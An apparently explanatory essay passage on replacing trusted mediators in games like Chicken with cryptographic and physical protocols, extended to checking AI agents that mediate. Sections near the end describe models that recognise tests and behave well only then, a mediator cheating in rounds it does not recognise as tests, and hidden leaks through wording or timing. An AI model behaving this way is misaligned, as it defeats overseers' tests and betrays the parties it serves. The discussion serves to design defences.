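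### Two players draw their own advice

In Chicken, the players want to draw one of three pairs of actions so that each learns only their own action. Two players with unlimited computing power can't do this by talking. Imre Bárány proved that talking gets them only what they could get from a public lottery over the game's Nash equilibria, so they can't both earn more than 14/3.

A larger group can replace a mediator by talk alone, because some players can help hide information from others. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, consider groups in which up to $k$ players may deviate together for gain and up to $t$ others may do anything. Such a group needs more than $3k+3t$ players, or more than $4k+4t$ if messages can arrive after unpredictable delays. Guarding against a single selfish player therefore takes four players, or five with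 delays.

Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem*, found a way for two players in 2000. They assumed that the players have limited computing power and so can't break encryption. Suppose player 1 holds the private key 6 from the earlier examples, and that 0 stands for "yield" and 1 for "dare":

1. Player 1 shuffles the three pairs, encrypts each action separately and sends the list. Say the order is (dare, yield), (yield, yield), (yield, dare), with player 1's action first.
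2. Player 2 can't read the list and picks an entry blindly, say the third. Player 1's action in it appears as 20 and 16. Player 2 multiplies this by an encryption of zero, 5 and 8, and sends back the result, 8 and 13.
3. Player 1 decrypts 8 and 13, gets 0 and learns "yield", but can't tell which entry it came from.
4. Player 1 reveals player 2's half of every entry, in order: yield, yield, dare. Player 1 also reveals the random numbers behind them, so that player 2 can redo the encryption. Player 2 looks up the third entry and learns "dare".

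If player 2 had picked the first or second entry, they would have learned "yield" without knowing whether player 1 had "dare" or "yield", just as with a mediator. The draw is fair if player 1 shuffles at random or player 2 picks at random, so a player who randomizes properly doesn't need to trust the other to do the same.

Both players could still cheat. Player 1 could fill the list with three copies of (dare, yield). Player 2 could ignore the list, send back a fresh encryption of "yield", and then dare. Player 1 therefore has to prove that the list contains the agreed pairs, and player 2 has to prove that the returned action came from the list. Dodis and colleagues use much the same proofs as mix-nets, and fit the whole exchange into five messages.

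### When a player quits halfway

Player 1 learns their advice first, and could quit if they don't like it. Dodis and colleagues have player 2 respond by holding player 1 to the lowest payoff player 2 can force. In Chicken, player 2 would dare, and player 1 could then do no better than yield and get 2. Following the advice to yield gives player 1 an average of 4, so they have no reason to quit.

Player 2 would willingly carry out this threat, since daring earns 7 when the other player yields. In other games, the punishment may also hurt the player who imposes it. If a player expects the other not to follow through, the threat won't deter them from quitting.

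Game theorists usually rule out empty threats by requiring every player's plan to be the best available at every point in the game, even points the players should never reach. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen explain in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* why no cryptographic protocol can pass this test. For any particular encrypted message, some short program happens to contain the answer, so no single program responds best to every message. They use a weaker test, in which a threat counts as empty only if a player could gain by ignoring it, assuming that nobody makes empty threats from then on. Their protocol passes, but it handles only mixtures of Nash equilibria, so it can't give both players in Chicken more than 14/3.

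In *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen identified which advice two players can generate themselves without relying on empty threats. Each recommendation must give the player who receives it an expected payoff at least as high as in that player's worst Nash equilibrium. The Chicken rule qualifies because "yield" gives an expected payoff of 4 and "dare" gives 7, while the worst equilibrium gives 2.

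Other attractive rules fail, and Hubáček and colleagues construct examples for every number of actions per player from four up. Suppose a game has only one Nash equilibrium, worth 4 to each player. A mediator's advice would be worth 5 on average, but one recommendation to player 2 is worth only 3. On hearing it, player 2 wants to break off the arrangement, because the players would then fall back on the equilibrium and get 4. Player 1 can threaten something worse but has no reason to carry out the threat.

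Even if player 2 is the last to receive advice, when there is nothing left to interrupt, they can still show player 1 everything they have seen. In the encrypted list protocol, they can reveal which entry they picked and the random number they used to disguise it. Once player 1 knows player 2's advice, only a Nash equilibrium is stable. A mediator's private spoken advice leaves no such proof, but the protocol's record is a receipt, much like the random number in Helios, and a disappointed player can use it to get out of the deal.

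The players cannot always get by with simpler cryptography. In a version of Chicken with larger payoffs, the three-outcome rule is worth 14 to each player. Hubáček and colleagues show that any protocol that achieves this can be turned into oblivious transfer, in which a sender transmits a bit that arrives half the time, without learning whether it arrived. Two parties who have oblivious transfer can compute anything together in secret, so a protocol for this game is no easier to build than one for secret computation in general. *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography* (Azar, 2026) proves a similar result for a sender who must give a receiver a random signal and a certificate that it was drawn properly, without learning the signal. One application is bank stress tests, where a regulator could no longer choose after the fact which result reaches depositors.

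### Envelopes and a ballot shuffler

*Verifiably Secure Devices*, by Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, uses the equipment of a paper election instead of encryption. The players sit round a table with identical small envelopes, larger envelopes that hold up to five small ones, and a machine like a lottery drum that shuffles sealed envelopes. An operator, either a person or a machine, carries out a fixed list of steps while everyone watches.

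Chicken needs only three large envelopes. The operator puts one pair of actions in each, with player 1's action in one small envelope and player 2's in another. The machine shuffles the large envelopes, and the operator opens one, hands each player their small envelope and destroys the rest. Everyone saw the envelopes being filled, so they know the odds are right, but nobody, including the operator, knows what both players received.

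A mediator that takes reports needs more elaborate steps. To enter one bit, a player watches the operator prepare an envelope containing 0 and another containing 1. The player takes both behind their back, either swaps them or keeps their order, and puts them back on the table. The operator keeps the first and destroys the second. A player who does nothing enters a 0, so in principle nobody can block the computation by refusing to take part.

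The operator then has to calculate with bits that stay sealed. Izmalkov and colleagues represent each bit by five small envelopes whose contents spell out an order of the numbers 1 to 5. The order 12345 stands for 0, and 12453 stands for 1. A basic step finds the order that undoes a sealed one. If the sealed order is 12453, it goes like this:

1. Below the sealed envelopes, the operator publicly lays out a second row containing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and puts each column into a large envelope.
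2. The machine shuffles the five large envelopes, and the operator takes the columns out again. The upper row might now contain 5, 1, 3, 4, 2, and the lower row 4, 1, 5, 3, 2.
3. The operator privately reads the upper row and reseals it. Thanks to the shuffle, all 120 orders are equally likely whatever the bit was, so the operator learns nothing about it.
4. The operator puts the columns back into large envelopes, secretly rearranges them so that the upper row runs from 1 to 5, and opens that row in front of everyone.

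The lower row, still sealed, now contains 12534, the order that undoes 12453. The players have seen only 12345, which proves that the operator arranged the columns correctly. A correct run always produces this same public record, whatever the players entered, so any other record exposes a mistake.

A similar step applies one sealed order after another. Together, these steps let the operator work out whether two bits are both 1, using a 1986 discovery by David Barrington. The operator applies the first order, then a relabelled version of the second, then undoes the first and then the second. If either bit is 0, its order moves nothing and the other order cancels itself out. If both bits are 1, the orders don't cancel, because applying them in a different sequence gives a different result. With further steps for flipping, copying and randomly drawing bits, the operator can follow any recommendation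 rule that a computer could.

*Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) compares this with an easier method for two players. The operator makes a grid of sealed answers with a row for every possible report by player 1 and a column for every possible report by player 2. Player 1 secretly moves the row for their report to the top, player 2 secretly moves the column for theirs to the left, and the operator opens the top-left envelope. This works well for yes-or-no reports, which need four envelopes. With reports of 150 bits each, it would take 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than there are particles in the universe.

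The number of steps in the five-envelope method grows only in proportion to the size of the calculation, but the method is still very slow by hand. Going by the counts in *Perfect Implementation*, checking whether two bits are both 1 takes roughly 300 operations, so comparing two ten-bit bids would take thousands. All the players also have to be in the room to make sure nobody peeks into an envelope.

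The players still have to trust the operator not to do something outrageous, such as burning the envelopes, but everyone would see it. If the operator walks out, a replacement can carry on, since everything needed is on the table. In an earlier design, from 2005, each player held a share of the calculation, and a player who left took that share with them. Izmalkov and colleagues imagine a government holding a series of linked auctions. After it has sold its gas and then its oil, one of the bidders commits suicide, and the government can neither finish the series nor fairly undo it. For the same reason, the cryptographers' association couldn't finish its count after a trustee lost his key.

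### How a shared coin can spoil the advice

A fixed public record also prevents a subtler problem. Izmalkov and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which Row chooses A, B, C or D and Column chooses E, F, G or H. Any combination missing from this table brings both of them an unlimited loss:

| Row plays | Column plays | Row gets | Column gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | E | 100 | 0 |
| B | F | 0 | 100 |
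| C | G | 4 | 4 |
| C | H | 1 | 5 |
| D | G | 5 | 1 |
| D | H | 0 | 0 |

The last four rows are a game of Chicken. Society would like the players to stay in those rows, so a mediator draws (C, G), (C, H) or (D, G) with equal probability and tells each player their own action. Each earns (4 + 1 + 5)/3 = 10/3 on average. The players would much rather toss a coin between (A, E) and (B, F), which would earn them 50 each, but they are in separate rooms and have no coin that both can see.

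They can't use the mediator's advice as a coin flip either. If Row hears C, Column is equally likely to have heard G or H, so any use of the advice to choose between the top two rows risks a mismatch and an unlimited loss.

Suppose the 2005 envelope protocol replaces the mediator. At one point it opens five shuffled envelopes in public. Their order reveals nothing about the advice, but it gives both players the same random result. Half of the 120 possible orders take an even number of swaps to sort, and half take an odd number. Without sending each other a message, the players can ignore the advice, play (A, E) if the number is even and (B, F) if it is odd, and collect 50 each on average. A protocol that lets them exchange messages, like the one with the encrypted list, makes this even easier, because they can toss a coin together. The 2008 protocol shows them 12345 every time, so they can't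 use the order as a coin.

Izmalkov and colleagues compare this stray randomness to the pollution from producing energy. The randomness is harmless if the players have no moves left. In *Perfect Implementation*, the operator opens shuffled envelopes in public after the players have handed in their reports, and the rule decides the outcome.

Whether stray randomness is bad also depends on whom the mediator works for. Two companies that hired a mediator to help them would welcome getting 50 instead of 10/3, but the public would not if the two were supposed to be competing. In practice, the companies would hardly need the protocol to get shared randomness, since both could look up the last digit of the same share price.

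### Signals hidden in a protocol

Encrypted protocols also let players send each other hidden messages. A bidder can keep trying new random numbers until the encrypted bid begins with an even digit, which another bidder recognises as a signal to stay out. Izmalkov and colleagues calculate that a player with a ten-bit report has 1,025 options with a trusted mediator, including quitting, but can easily have more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in a cryptographic protocol.

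A protocol is collusion-free if the players cannot use it to signal to each other. This is a stronger requirement than receipt-freeness because it rules out even messages they cannot prove.

The envelopes provide much of both. A player who swaps envelopes behind their back leaves no evidence of what they reported, and the record is fixed, so players can't use it to signal. A player could still keep the envelope containing their advice and show it to someone. Izmalkov and colleagues therefore suggest that the operator briefly show the player the contents and then destroy the envelope.

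Alwen, Katz and colleagues (2012), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation*, found that a collusion-free protocol can still help players collude if they have another way to communicate. Suppose the mediator also stores messages. Player 1 leaves a 256-bit message and gets a random 128-bit ticket, which player 2 can present to collect the message. If the players have no other contact, player 2 would have to guess the ticket, which is practically impossible, so the protocol is collusion-free. But if player 1 can send player 2 the 128-bit ticket some other way, player 2 can collect the whole 256-bit message.

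A collusion-preserving protocol lets players communicate no more than they could with a trusted mediator and whatever outside channel they already have. Alwen and colleagues achieve this by connecting every player only to a central mediator. The players can't use the protocol to collude if the mediator is honest. A dishonest mediator can let them collude, but it still can't read their reports or falsify the results. The players therefore have to trust the mediator to prevent such collusion and to deliver everyone's results, but no longer to keep secrets or calculate correctly.

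Players who can communicate directly with one another can't have a collusion-free protocol for any nontrivial task. The envelope protocols avoid this problem by seating everyone at one table, but they also need at least one honest player to watch each step. Alwen and colleagues point out that two dishonest players who carry out part of a larger protocol alone could tell each other anything.

### Public advice backed by deposits

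Hubáček and Yeo give up on private advice. They use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules:

1. Each player pays a deposit into the contract.
2. The contract draws a pair of actions and publishes it.
3. The players play the game.
4. Both players tell the contract at the same moment whether the other one obeyed. The contract destroys the deposit of anyone whom the other player reports, and returns the rest.

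The contract never sees the game itself, so everything depends on these reports. If $S$ is the set of outcomes the contract may draw, player $i$ deposits

$$d_i = \max_a u_i(a) - \min_{a \in S} u_i(a) + 1.$$

With the three-outcome rule in Chicken, that is 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. Suppose the contract draws (6, 6). A player who obeys gets 6 and recovers the deposit, while a player who dares gets 7 but loses 6. (In their own worked example, Hubáček and Yeo use a deposit of 10, more than the formula requires.)

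The players can do even better with a contract that always tells both to yield. Each then earns 6 instead of the 5 they earn with private advice, and the deposit required by the formula is only 2.

The contract takes no private reports, and it works only if each player can see what the other did. It also can't recommend an outcome that both players would want to change. If it drew the crash, they could agree to do something else and then confirm that they had both done so.

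The reports in step 4 are another weak point. A player's own deposit doesn't depend on what they say about the other player, so they neither gain nor lose by telling the truth. But their report can destroy the other player's deposit, and they could threaten to do this unless the other player pays them. A bare threat isn't very effective, because the extortioner might take the payment and destroy the deposit anyway. But the extortioner can set up a second contract that locks away a larger sum of their own money and returns it only if they keep their word.

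Hubáček and Yeo show that a victim with at least as much money as the extortionist can answer with a counter-threat. They conclude that their protocol is safe from extortion if every recommended outcome gives both players equal payoffs. In Chicken, only the recommendation that both players yield meets this condition. With one possible recommendation, there is no need for a random draw, and the contract merely enforces an agreement the players could have written themselves.

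### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

The mediator can also stay and prove that it followed the rule. Canetti and colleagues show how to do this even if the rule is secret. With their method, Goethe could have done without his leaky lawyer:

1. Goethe publishes a commitment to his minimum price, with a zero-knowledge proof that his selling rule has the properties he promises, for example that the publisher can't gain by understating what the poem is worth to him.
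2. The publisher makes a bid.
3. Goethe announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the committed price. If the bid was too low, the publisher learns only that the price was higher.

Canetti and colleagues define secrecy by comparing two hypothetical runs of the protocol with different rules but the same reports and outcome. Someone who sees every message from both runs must be unable to tell which rule belongs to which run with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. If the designer did not fix the rule in advance, or the outcome does not follow from it, the proof must fail except with a tiny probability. For random rules, the designer can prove that an outcome was drawn with the committed odds while keeping those odds secret.

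In Chicken, the odds are public but the draw is secret. To make the draw fair, the mediator and both players can each commit to 0, 1 or 2, and then only the players open their commitments. The three numbers are added and divided by 3, and the remainder selects one of the three outcomes. The mediator then tells each player their action and proves in zero knowledge that it matches the selected outcome. If player 1 picks a number at random, the draw is fair even if player 2 has bribed the mediator. Player 1 still can't work out the result, because the mediator's number stays hidden.

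The mediator knows the result and can secretly reveal player 1's action to player 2. A proof that the mediator followed the rule can't rule out such a leak. The protocol by Canetti and colleagues protects the designer's secrets but not the players', because the players report directly to the designer.

### Auctions with secret bids

Auctions share features with both elections and mediation. They usually have few participants, each with enough at stake to pay for checks, and their rules must compare bids instead of adding them up. The result is mostly public, as in an election, but the losers may want their bids kept secret permanently.

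An auctioneer can open sealed bids in private or in front of everyone. Izmalkov and colleagues point out that if the winner pays the second-highest bid, the item can go to the wrong person either way. Bidders who distrust the auctioneer will bid too low in the private version, and bidders who care about secrecy will disguise what the item is worth to them in the public one.

David Parkes, Michael Rabin, Stuart Shieber and Christopher Thorpe designed an auction that avoids this choice. Bidders post commitments to encrypted bids before the deadline, and the auctioneer can read the bids only afterwards. The auctioneer then announces the winner and the price, and proves that both follow from the posted bids. An auctioneer who sees bids of 100 and 60 cannot then invent a runner-up at 99. The auctioneer could still enter a bid under a false name, much as election officials might add ballots for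 people who never voted, but only before seeing the real bids. The auctioneer also eventually learns all the bids and could leak them.

Rabin also worked with Ronald Rivest on a voting system whose proofs need little more than commitments. They split each secret number into two random-looking parts. In arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by 23, a 9 might become 15 and 17 in one place and 4 and 5 in another. To prove that both pairs add up to the same number, the prover commits to all four parts and announces that the first parts differ by 11. The second parts must then differ by 12, because 11 and 12 add up to 23, which leaves a remainder of 0. A checker picks "first" or "second" at random, and the prover opens only those parts. One part alone reveals nothing about the 9. If the second pair had been 4 and 4, which add up to 8, the second parts would have differed by 13, and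 the checker would have had a 50% chance of noticing. With twenty independently split copies, a false claim goes undetected about once in a million times.

Bidders can also be bribed or coerced. The leader of a bidding ring may order the other members to bid low and demand proof that they did. If bids are ordinary commitments, a member can prove a bid by revealing the random number used to make it. Masayuki Abe and Koutarou Suzuki designed a receipt-free auction in 2002 to prevent this. Bidders use commitments that they can open in more than one way, and they give the true opening to the auctioneers through a private booth. A member can then bid high and show the ring leader a false opening for a low bid. However, the ring will find out if that member wins, because the auction has to deliver the goods to the winner.

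## How could an AI mediator be checked as an election is?

AI systems already mediate between people. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026), pairs of people bargained over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new deal, which replaced the old one only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms.

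The veto protects both sides from a proposal worse than the deal they already have, but it doesn't stop a biased mediator from giving one side nearly all of the improvement, since the other side would see only an offer slightly better than the old deal. A buyer who confides a launch deadline to the mediator also can't tell whether the seller has heard about it.

### A protocol for Chicken

The protocol below is a construction for illustration, put together from the election tools described earlier. It is not an existing system.

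Two AI agents direct delivery trucks towards a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can dare or yield. If both deliveries are urgent, the payoffs are those of Chicken. An agent whose delivery isn't urgent gets 6 by yielding, whatever the other does, and less by daring. Only the agent itself knows whether its delivery is urgent, so it now has something to report. The mediator uses this rule:

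- If both deliveries are urgent, it draws one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3.
- If only one is urgent, that agent dares and the other yields.
- If neither is urgent, both yield.

A round then has five steps:

1. The mediator posts the rule and its public key on a bulletin board. Both agents compare fingerprints of what they see.
2. Each agent encrypts its report, 1 for urgent or 0 for not urgent, and posts it with a proof that it contains 0 or 1. With the small key used earlier, two urgent reports could appear as 10, 7 and 4, 10.
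3. The mediator and both agents prepare the draw with the three-number method from the previous section, in which only the agents open their numbers. If the agents picked 2 and 2 and the mediator picked 1, the remainder is 2, which could stand for "agent 1 yields, agent 2 dares".
4. The mediator posts a commitment to each recommendation. For agent 1 it could post 9, which is a 0 for "yield" with the random number 5. For agent 2 it could post 2, which is a 1 for "dare" with the random number 4. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that both recommendations follow from the reports, the three numbers and the rule.
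5. The agents say whether the round was a test. If it was, everyone opens everything and discards the round. If it wasn't, the mediator privately sends each agent the random number that opens its own recommendation. Agent 1 receives the 5, finds that 2⁵ leaves 9, and knows that its commitment contains "yield".

The proof in step 4 is easy because the two reports and the mediator's hidden number can combine in only twelve ways. The mediator lists all twelve combinations with the rule's recommendations for each. It then proves the true combination and fakes proofs for the other eleven, as in the proof that a ballot contains 0 or 1. Canetti and colleagues give a procedure for claims of this kind.

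| Step | Election lesson | Who can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Posting the rule | Helios fixes the key and the questions before anyone votes | Anyone |
| 2. Posting reports | Voters find their own ballots on the board, and a proof rules out a ballot worth 100 votes | Each agent checks its own report; anyone checks the proofs |
| 3. Choosing numbers | Several trustees create the election key, so no single one controls it | Anyone sees the agents' numbers; an agent that picked at random knows that the draw was fair |
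| 4. Posting recommendations | Trustees prove the result without opening ballots | Anyone checks the proof |
| 5. Testing | The Benaloh challenge opens only ballots that won't count | Both agents, and anyone who reads the opened record |
| 5. Delivering advice | Voters look up only their own ballots | Only the agent concerned |

Past failures show how some of the details must be handled. Agent 2 could copy agent 1's encrypted report and submit it as its own, and would then hear "dare" only if agent 1's delivery was urgent. To prevent this, the hash in each proof must cover the agent's name, the round and the whole claim. The mediator must also derive the bases 2 and 3 from a public text, so that it can't open a "yield" as a "dare".

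Step 3 is vulnerable if agent 2 colludes with the mediator. The two know the outcome as soon as agent 1 opens its number, and agent 2 can then refuse to open its own. If the rules replaced a missing number with 0, they could choose between two outcomes, and so could get their favourite two times in three instead of one in three. To discourage this, the agents could pay deposits that they lose if they refuse to open their numbers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how cryptocurrencies combine cryptographic limits with financial penalties, and suggests that similar ideas could work for AI agents. Another remedy is a time-lock puzzle, which anyone can solve by running a computer for a set time. Hubáček and Yeo use such puzzles so that neither player can wait to see what the other tells their contract. Here, a puzzle would let agent 1 recover the missing number.

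*Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (Kwon, 2025) describes a working system with much the same structure. People commit on a bulletin board to their private data and to random numbers of their own. An analyst then publishes a median, with some randomness deliberately added to protect their privacy, and proves that it came from the committed data with the announced odds. For up to 7,000 entries, making the proof takes minutes and checking it takes less than a second. However, the system publishes one result for everybody, and it assumes that the people who supply data follow the protocol and don't collude, which rivals at a bridge can't assume about each other.

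### Why commit before the test?

For a rule with twelve cases, the proof in step 4 already stops the mediator from giving false advice, so the tests mainly catch faults in the agents' own software. For example, an agent that meant to report "urgent" will notice if the opened report contains a 0. Tests matter much more when the mediator is a language model and it is impractical to prove how it reached its recommendation.

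Developers already test such models, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in the models it tests before release. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one kind of test, Anthropic's analysis linked internal signs that the model recognized a test to a choice the model made. The figure was 36% or less for three other recent Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this recognition made the model behave better or worse.

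The Benaloh challenge helps because the model has to commit to its recommendation before anyone reveals whether the round counts or is a test, so the model can't use that information to cheat only in rounds that count. The request itself can still contain clues, so test requests have to look real.

Suppose the agents run 20 rounds, secretly pick one at random to count, and use the other 19 as tests. A mediator that falsifies one round has a 5% chance of hitting the round that counts and a 95% chance of getting caught. Few voters would fill in 20 ballots to cast one, but software can run 20 rounds. If the mediator recognizes each test with probability 90% and cheats in every round it doesn't recognize as a test, it avoids getting caught about 14% of the time. If it recognizes 99% of tests, that rises to about 83%.

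Since a test opens everything, the agents have to put made-up reports into the test rounds. If each report is one bit, they can toss a coin. If a report is several pages about a company's costs and plans, they need 19 convincing fakes. They could ask a language model to write them or adapt reports from old deals that no longer need to stay secret. If they reuse old reports, the mediator must keep no memory of earlier sessions, or it might recognize the material.

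A bribed mediator is harder to check. The agents must agree beforehand which rounds are tests, without telling the mediator. If agent 2 has bribed the mediator, agent 2 will tell it which round is real, and the mediator will pass the tests. Agent 1 can't solve this by choosing the test rounds alone, because agent 2 wouldn't know when to submit its real report. Outside auditors could play both agents, much as Helios lets anyone test a ballot, but the mediator could treat the auditors honestly and cheat only when working with agent 2. Agent 1 then has to rely on the proof in step 4, if the rule is simple enough to have one.

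### What does each agent learn about the other?

Everyone who checks an election checks the same total, but at the bridge only the mediator sees both recommendations, and each agent can open just one. The public proof covers both without revealing either. For auctions with many buyers, Canetti and colleagues suggest instead that the seller tell each buyer only their own result and prove to that buyer alone that it follows from the rule.

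Neither method proves that the advice arrived. If agent 1 says it never received the 5, an outsider can't tell whether the mediator failed to send it or the agent is lying. The mediator could instead encrypt the 5 with agent 1's public key, post the ciphertext on the board and prove that the encrypted value opens the commitment. Anyone could then see that agent 1 had been given its advice, without seeing what the advice was.

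With only two agents, advice can reveal a great deal about the other side. As in the original game, "dare" gives away that the rival heard "yield", but here the advice can also reveal reports. If agent 1 has an urgent delivery and hears "yield", agent 2's delivery must be urgent too, since the rule would otherwise have told agent 1 to dare. If agent 1 hears "dare", and half of all deliveries are urgent, the chance that agent 2's delivery is urgent falls from 1/2 to

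$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac12\cdot 1}=\frac14.$$

Because there are only two agents, neither can be hidden among many participants, so they can only decide before taking part whether to accept what the rule will reveal.

The mediator learns everything and could tell agent 2 what agent 1 reported. Splitting its key among trustees would make such a leak harder, but the trustees would have to work out the recommendations together without decrypting the reports. That is manageable for twelve cases but much harder for a complicated rule.

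### What if the rule is a large model?

Simple proofs between AI agents are already fast. In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) built a system in which a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a $10 million limit without revealing the amount. On one ordinary processor core, a proof that a number lies in a given range takes 6.2 milliseconds to make and 1.0 millisecond to check, and it fits in 608 bytes. Agents send these proofs over MCP and Agent2Agent, standards for connecting AI agents to tools and to each other. The hash in each proof covers the particular order, so an agent can't reuse the proof for another order.

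Other designs apply the same idea to an agent's actions. In *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an agent that passes a task to another attaches a proof that the task fits a committed policy, without revealing the task's contents to the routing system. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes certificates that let anyone check an action against an agreed policy without repeating the calculation.

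These methods need a rule that someone can write as equations, and a mediator such as the one that interviewed the domain traders has no such rule. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes as the time needed to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters produced one answer. That is roughly 145,000 times as long as the proof about the number took, and the best models are probably much larger.

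Without such a proof, the parties could run the mediator in secure hardware, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program it is running. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model this way as a trusted third party. In its example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the inputs it may receive and the only two answers it may give, "first" or "second". The model keeps no memory afterwards.

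Limiting the answers is useful even if the model turns out to be untrustworthy. A mediator that can only answer "dare" or "yield" can pass on at most one bit in its answer, while one that writes proposals in ordinary prose could hide a rival's whole price list in the wording. (A model could also leak information through the time it takes to reply, unless the system always answers at a fixed moment.)

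Shumailov and colleagues concede that these guarantees are weaker than cryptographic ones, because nobody can prove that a model will always follow a prompt in ordinary language. They add that a full check requires the operator to disclose all of its code and often the model itself, which rules out many commercial systems. When they wrote in January 2025, the secure modes of leading AI chips did not keep data in memory confidential. *Conditional Recall* (2025) cites attacks that extract secrets from secure hardware by observing its timing or memory access patterns.

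Most agents reach a model through a company's online service, which is even harder to check. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and having several computers repeat the work, and finds none of them sufficient for such agents. Secure hardware, for instance, would usually require the company to rebuild its service. Yet the parties have good reason to want evidence of which model they are using. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites audits that found sellers of model access making deceptive claims about the models they served.

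A mediator that uses the agreed model can still favor one side by repeating a question until the model gives a favorable answer. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) addresses this problem in a system where an AI agent must prove that each action complies with a contract before taking it. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. When they sign the contract, the parties fix the model and prompt used to rate hotels. If the model gives a 5 to a hotel that pays the agency commission, the agent gets the same 5 when it asks again, because the system has recorded the first rating. The first time a mediator asks the model a question, it should likewise post a commitment to the answer.

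The mediator could also use a model for as little as possible. At the bridge, a model could read two long reports and decide only whether each delivery is urgent. The table of twelve cases would determine the rest, and a proof would verify that step. The parties would then need tests and attestation only for the model's two judgements.

### An agent has no voting booth

A voter can see something in a booth and leave with no record of it, but an AI agent usually can't, because its owner can read its logs and memory. Agent 1's owner can keep the 5 as a receipt proving to anyone that the mediator told the agent to yield. Some receipt-free voting schemes use proofs that can be faked, but these wouldn't help if the owner records each message as it arrives.

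TRIP's envelopes wouldn't work for software either, because they rely on voters being bad at mental arithmetic. An AI agent can do the arithmetic by running a program, so anyone who controls the agent could dictate a choice and later check whether the agent made it.

An owner is normally entitled to know what their own agent does, but the agent may have learned the other side's secrets. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who wants to sell an idea. If the inventor reveals it first, the buyer can use it without paying, so the inventor reveals nothing and the sale fails. The paper proposes letting two AI agents negotiate inside secure hardware. Bottazzi and Park explain in *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) that the program releases the final agreement if the agents reach one and deletes everything if they don't.

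The hardware works like a voting booth, but with the weaknesses described above. It can make agents forget only what nobody needs afterwards, so it can't erase a recommendation that has to reach whoever drives the truck.

### Many agents, one checker

Many voters never check their ballots, but software can check every proof in every round with very little computation. If all agents use the same software, however, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose ten agents use independently written checkers, each with a 10% chance of accepting a certain kind of forged proof. The chance that all ten accept it is one in ten billion, compared with 10% if they all use the same checker. Agents that rely on a mediator would therefore need checkers from several independent authors.

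Agents also have to act sensibly on the result of a check. Bottazzi and Park tested this with ten language models. Each model played an inventor's agent answering an investor's question, and another model scored how much of the invention the answer disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). They used ten inventions and ran each case five times.

| What the inventor's agent was told | Average disclosure |
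| --- | --- |
| The conversation isn't in secure hardware | 0.303 |
| The conversation is in secure hardware | 0.445 |
| The same, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| The same, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed. A bare claim of security raised average disclosure by 47%, and a passed check added only another 5% on average, though its effect varied widely between models. Seven disclosed more after a passed check, one of them more than twice as much, while three disclosed less, two of them by about 71%. Many of the models seem to resemble the voters who felt reassured by their codes without looking them up.

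None of the conversations took place in secure hardware and the check was simulated, so a model that disclosed little may have doubted what it was told. Newer models may also behave differently. But a language model doesn't have to be the one judging the evidence. In Gopalakrishna's system, a small conventional program checks the proofs and blocks any protected action without a valid one. An attacker's message can trick the language model into making false claims about an order, but the model can't produce a valid proof for them.

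A conventional program can have faults too. An early version of that system rejected every proof in one configuration because the two sides were inconsistent about whether the proof should cover an attestation. Tests of individual components missed the fault, and only a test of the whole system found it. A fault that rejects every proof stops work and so gets noticed, but a checker can accept forgeries for years without anyone noticing.

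### Does a valid proof mean that the reports are true?

An election only has to record each vote correctly, because whatever the voter chooses is the vote. A report to a mediator, however, can be a lie even when the proof attached to it is valid. At the bridge, the proof in step 2 shows that a report contains 0 or 1, but not that the delivery is urgent.

An agent with an order for $12.5 million can't prove that the amount is below a $10 million limit, but if it commits to $7.35 million instead, it can produce a valid proof about the wrong number. Gopalakrishna calls this the source-integrity gap. To close it, the agent would use secure hardware to run the program that reads the order. The hardware's attestation covers the commitment and the proof covers the attestation, so the agent can't pair a genuine attestation with a false proof, or the reverse. Gopalakrishna has tested this design only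 with a mock attestation service. Even real hardware would show only which program read the number, so that program would also need a secure connection to the company's records.

Checking the form of a message doesn't catch lies either. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) puts a program between two negotiating agents that rejects messages which break the rules, such as a bid revealed before bidding closes, but a lie that follows the rules still passes. Some reports, such as the lowest price an owner would accept, can't be checked against any company record.

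The mediator can instead choose a rule under which no agent gains by lying. Suppose half of all deliveries are urgent. An agent with an urgent delivery averages 5 against an urgent rival and gets 7 against any other, so it averages 6 if it is honest. If it reports "not urgent", the mediator tells it to yield. It then gets 2 or 6 by obeying, which averages 4, and 0 or 7 by daring, which averages 3.5. An agent with no urgent delivery gets 6 by yielding and can't do better by lying.

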